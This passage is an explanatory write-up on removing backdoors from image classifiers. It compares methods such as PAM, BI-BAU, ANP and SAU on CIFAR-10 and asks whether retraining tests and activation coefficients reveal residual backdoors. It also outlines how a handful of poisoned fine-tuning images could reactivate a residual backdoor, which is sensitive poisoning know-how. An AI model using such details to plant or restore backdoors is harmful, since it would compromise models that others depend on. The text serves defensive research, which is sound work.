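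PAM, the researchers' own method, is meant to remove the backdoor more thoroughly, using an estimated trigger because the real one is unknown. It calculates each training step at weights partway between those of the treated model and the backdoored model, where more of the backdoor is still active. Training therefore keeps working against the backdoor after the treated model's ASR is low. On ResNet-18, average ASR after the retraining test was 4.55%, and the treatment and test together lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

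### Does a fast return prove that something remained?

The return of a backdoor after retraining is weak evidence by itself that the backdoor was only inactive, because the test retrains on the same kind of data that created it, and any model can learn the trigger from enough poisoned images. Min and colleagues used five images with the patch and note that ten would significantly raise a clean model's ASR too. The useful number of poisoned images therefore falls in a narrow range, which a tester has to find by first trying different amounts on a clean model.

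The evidence for a residual backdoor is the difference in ASR between the treated and clean models after identical training. The FST-treated model reached 99.87% with the noise trigger, which is strong evidence because the clean model reached only 8.12%. If the clean model had reached 95%, the same result would be almost no evidence. Measuring ASR after every pass would also show which model learned faster when both reach 100%.

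An ordinary clean model may still be an imperfect control, because a treatment can make a model easier to train in general, for example by resetting its final layer. The treated model might then learn any new trigger faster. One could test this by applying the same treatment to a clean model before the retraining test. Another check would be to train both models on a trigger that neither has seen. If the treated model learned its old trigger quickly but the new one only as fast as the clean model did, a residual backdoor would be the best explanation.

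### A 2026 comparison of newer methods

In June 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues applied both the coefficient and the retraining test to several methods, including their new method, BI-BAU, in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Backdoor adversarial unlearning is meant for defenders who don't know the trigger. It searches for small changes to clean images that mislead the model, then trains the model on the changed images with their correct labels. Many such changes have nothing to do with the backdoor, so BI-BAU favours those that affect the model as the trigger would and interfere little with the model's ordinary task.

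The researchers call unlearning complete if the treated model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered data:

$$f_D(x)=f_C(x).$$

This is stricter than requiring a low ASR because it compares scores as well as labels. The patched cat that was 1 point short of "bird" would fail, since a clean model would put it 6 points short. The defender has no clean model to compare with, so BI-BAU can only approximate this goal.

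The table shows average results for ten triggers on CIFAR-10. Idealised unlearning trains on real triggered images with correct labels, much as exact purification does. RNP is another pruning method. BI-BAU has two versions, and the table shows the one that doesn't require the target label.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR after treatment | ASR after retraining test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Idealised unlearning | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
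| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |

The averages suggest that BI-BAU comes close to idealised unlearning, as Zhu, Wei and colleagues conclude, but two triggers account for almost all of the idealised method's 10.04% average. Its ASR returned to 70.80% for Refool, which adds a reflection to the image, and to 26.10% for the other trigger. Over the remaining eight triggers, ASR after the test averaged about 0.4% for idealised unlearning and 13% for BI-BAU.

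Interpreting the 70.80% also requires a clean model for comparison. The figure could mean that idealised unlearning left much of the Refool backdoor in place, or that any model learns this trigger quickly. The researchers say that clean models resist the test, but their table of results doesn't include one. In a separate experiment, a model they had trained almost entirely on clean data learned the backdoor rapidly when given the full set of poisoned images.

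The mixture of images in the test may also have mattered. The paper reports adding clean data equal to 0.02% of the training set, which is only 10 CIFAR-10 images, whereas Min and colleagues used 2%, or about 1,000. If 0.02% isn't a misprint, poisoned images made up between a tenth and a third of the data in the newer test, and a clean model might well learn a trigger from such a mixture.

The two studies got very different results for some methods. Both tested the patch on ResNet-18 with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, and both measured an ASR of 0.60% after ANP. The ASR then rose to 100% in the 2024 test, but only to 3.60% in the 2026 test. PAM did better in the 2024 test, with an ASR of 1.47% afterward, compared with 58.10% after the 2026 test. As with NoT in the federated tests, one result therefore isn't enough to rate a method in general.

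BI-BAU may also work less well in practice than its reported results suggest. The researchers chose different settings for different triggers, including the setting that balances backdoor removal against accuracy, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. On Tiny-ImageNet, BI-BAU lowered average clean accuracy from 47.82% to 36.29%, and ASR still averaged 31.91% after the retraining test. For one trigger, a faint wave pattern, ASR returned to 96.72%.

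### When the two tests disagree

Zhu, Wei and colleagues changed the scale of the backdoor existence coefficient because it sometimes fell below zero. On their scale, a clean model scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88, so the values aren't comparable with those from 2024. The table converts some of them back to the original 0-to-1 scale, but the newer study used only the last ten convolutional layers. WaNet is a trigger that slightly warps the image.

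| Method and trigger | Reported coefficient | Original scale | ASR after treatment | ASR after retraining test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANP, patch | 0.617 | 0.62 | 0.60% | 3.60% |
| SAU, patch | 0.173 | 0.11 | 3.00% | 96.90% |
| BI-BAU, patch | 0.150 | 0.07 | 2.70% | 3.60% |
| ANP, WaNet | 0.585 | 0.59 | 0.60% | 6.90% |
| SAU, WaNet | 0.177 | 0.11 | 1.80% | 96.10% |
| BI-BAU, WaNet | 0.176 | 0.11 | 1.30% | 12.80% |

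The coefficient suggests that ANP left much of both backdoors in place and SAU removed most of them, but the retraining test suggests the opposite. For WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficient, yet the attack success rate after retraining rose to 96.10% for SAU and only 12.80% for BI-BAU.

The coefficient measures how much the neurons' activity still resembles that of the backdoored model, while the retraining test measures how much training it takes to restore the backdoor. Pruning a few essential neurons could make the backdoor hard to restore while leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. A method could also change activity throughout the network in a way that a few training steps reverse, so a low coefficient doesn't rule out the backdoor returning quickly. The disagreement between the two measures may also come partly from differences between runs, since the study reports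 slightly different ASRs for the same treatments in different tables.

### When does a residual backdoor matter?

The danger depends on whether anyone can train the model further or alter the trigger. If a company runs a model on its own servers and never changes the weights, outsiders can't retrain it as the retraining test does. They may still be able to alter the trigger, but the comparison with clean models suggests that much of this risk exists even without a backdoor.

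Min and colleagues found a larger difference between treated and clean models when they tested altered triggers. ASR rose by an average of 66.13 points on treated models and stayed low on clean ones. However, the first version of their test also misled clean models, so they adjusted it to avoid misleading a model that stood in for the clean one. The low ASR on clean models is therefore partly due to how they designed the test. Triggers altered for one treatment had an average ASR of 32.1% on models given other treatments.

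A defender could try to disrupt altered triggers by adding random noise to every input, but this can make the model much less accurate. In one test by Zhu, Liang and Wu, noise reduced a treated model's clean accuracy to 70.12%, yet the ASR was still 74.57%.

If the weights are public, an attacker can train the model on poisoned images, but they could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model. A residual backdoor mainly reduces the number of poisoned images needed. The smaller number matters most when someone other than the attacker does the training. Suppose a company downloads a treated model and fine-tunes it on 1,000 images from the internet, and an attacker has added the trigger patch to five of them. In the 2024 test, five such images had almost no effect on a clean model but fully restored the patch's effect in most treated ones. The risk is similar for a federated model if a malicious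 client still takes part, because the model keeps training on that client's data.

An attacker may also intend the ASR to be low. Riaz and Yu reported in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (August 2026) that models with a deliberately lowered ASR can keep a bias toward the target label. In June 2025, researchers reported that ASR can rise after a model's owner carries out an unlearning request.

A residual backdoor matters for a deletion request even if nobody can exploit it. If a hospital planted the trigger in its own data and the model relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model learns it, the model is probably still influenced to some extent by that data.
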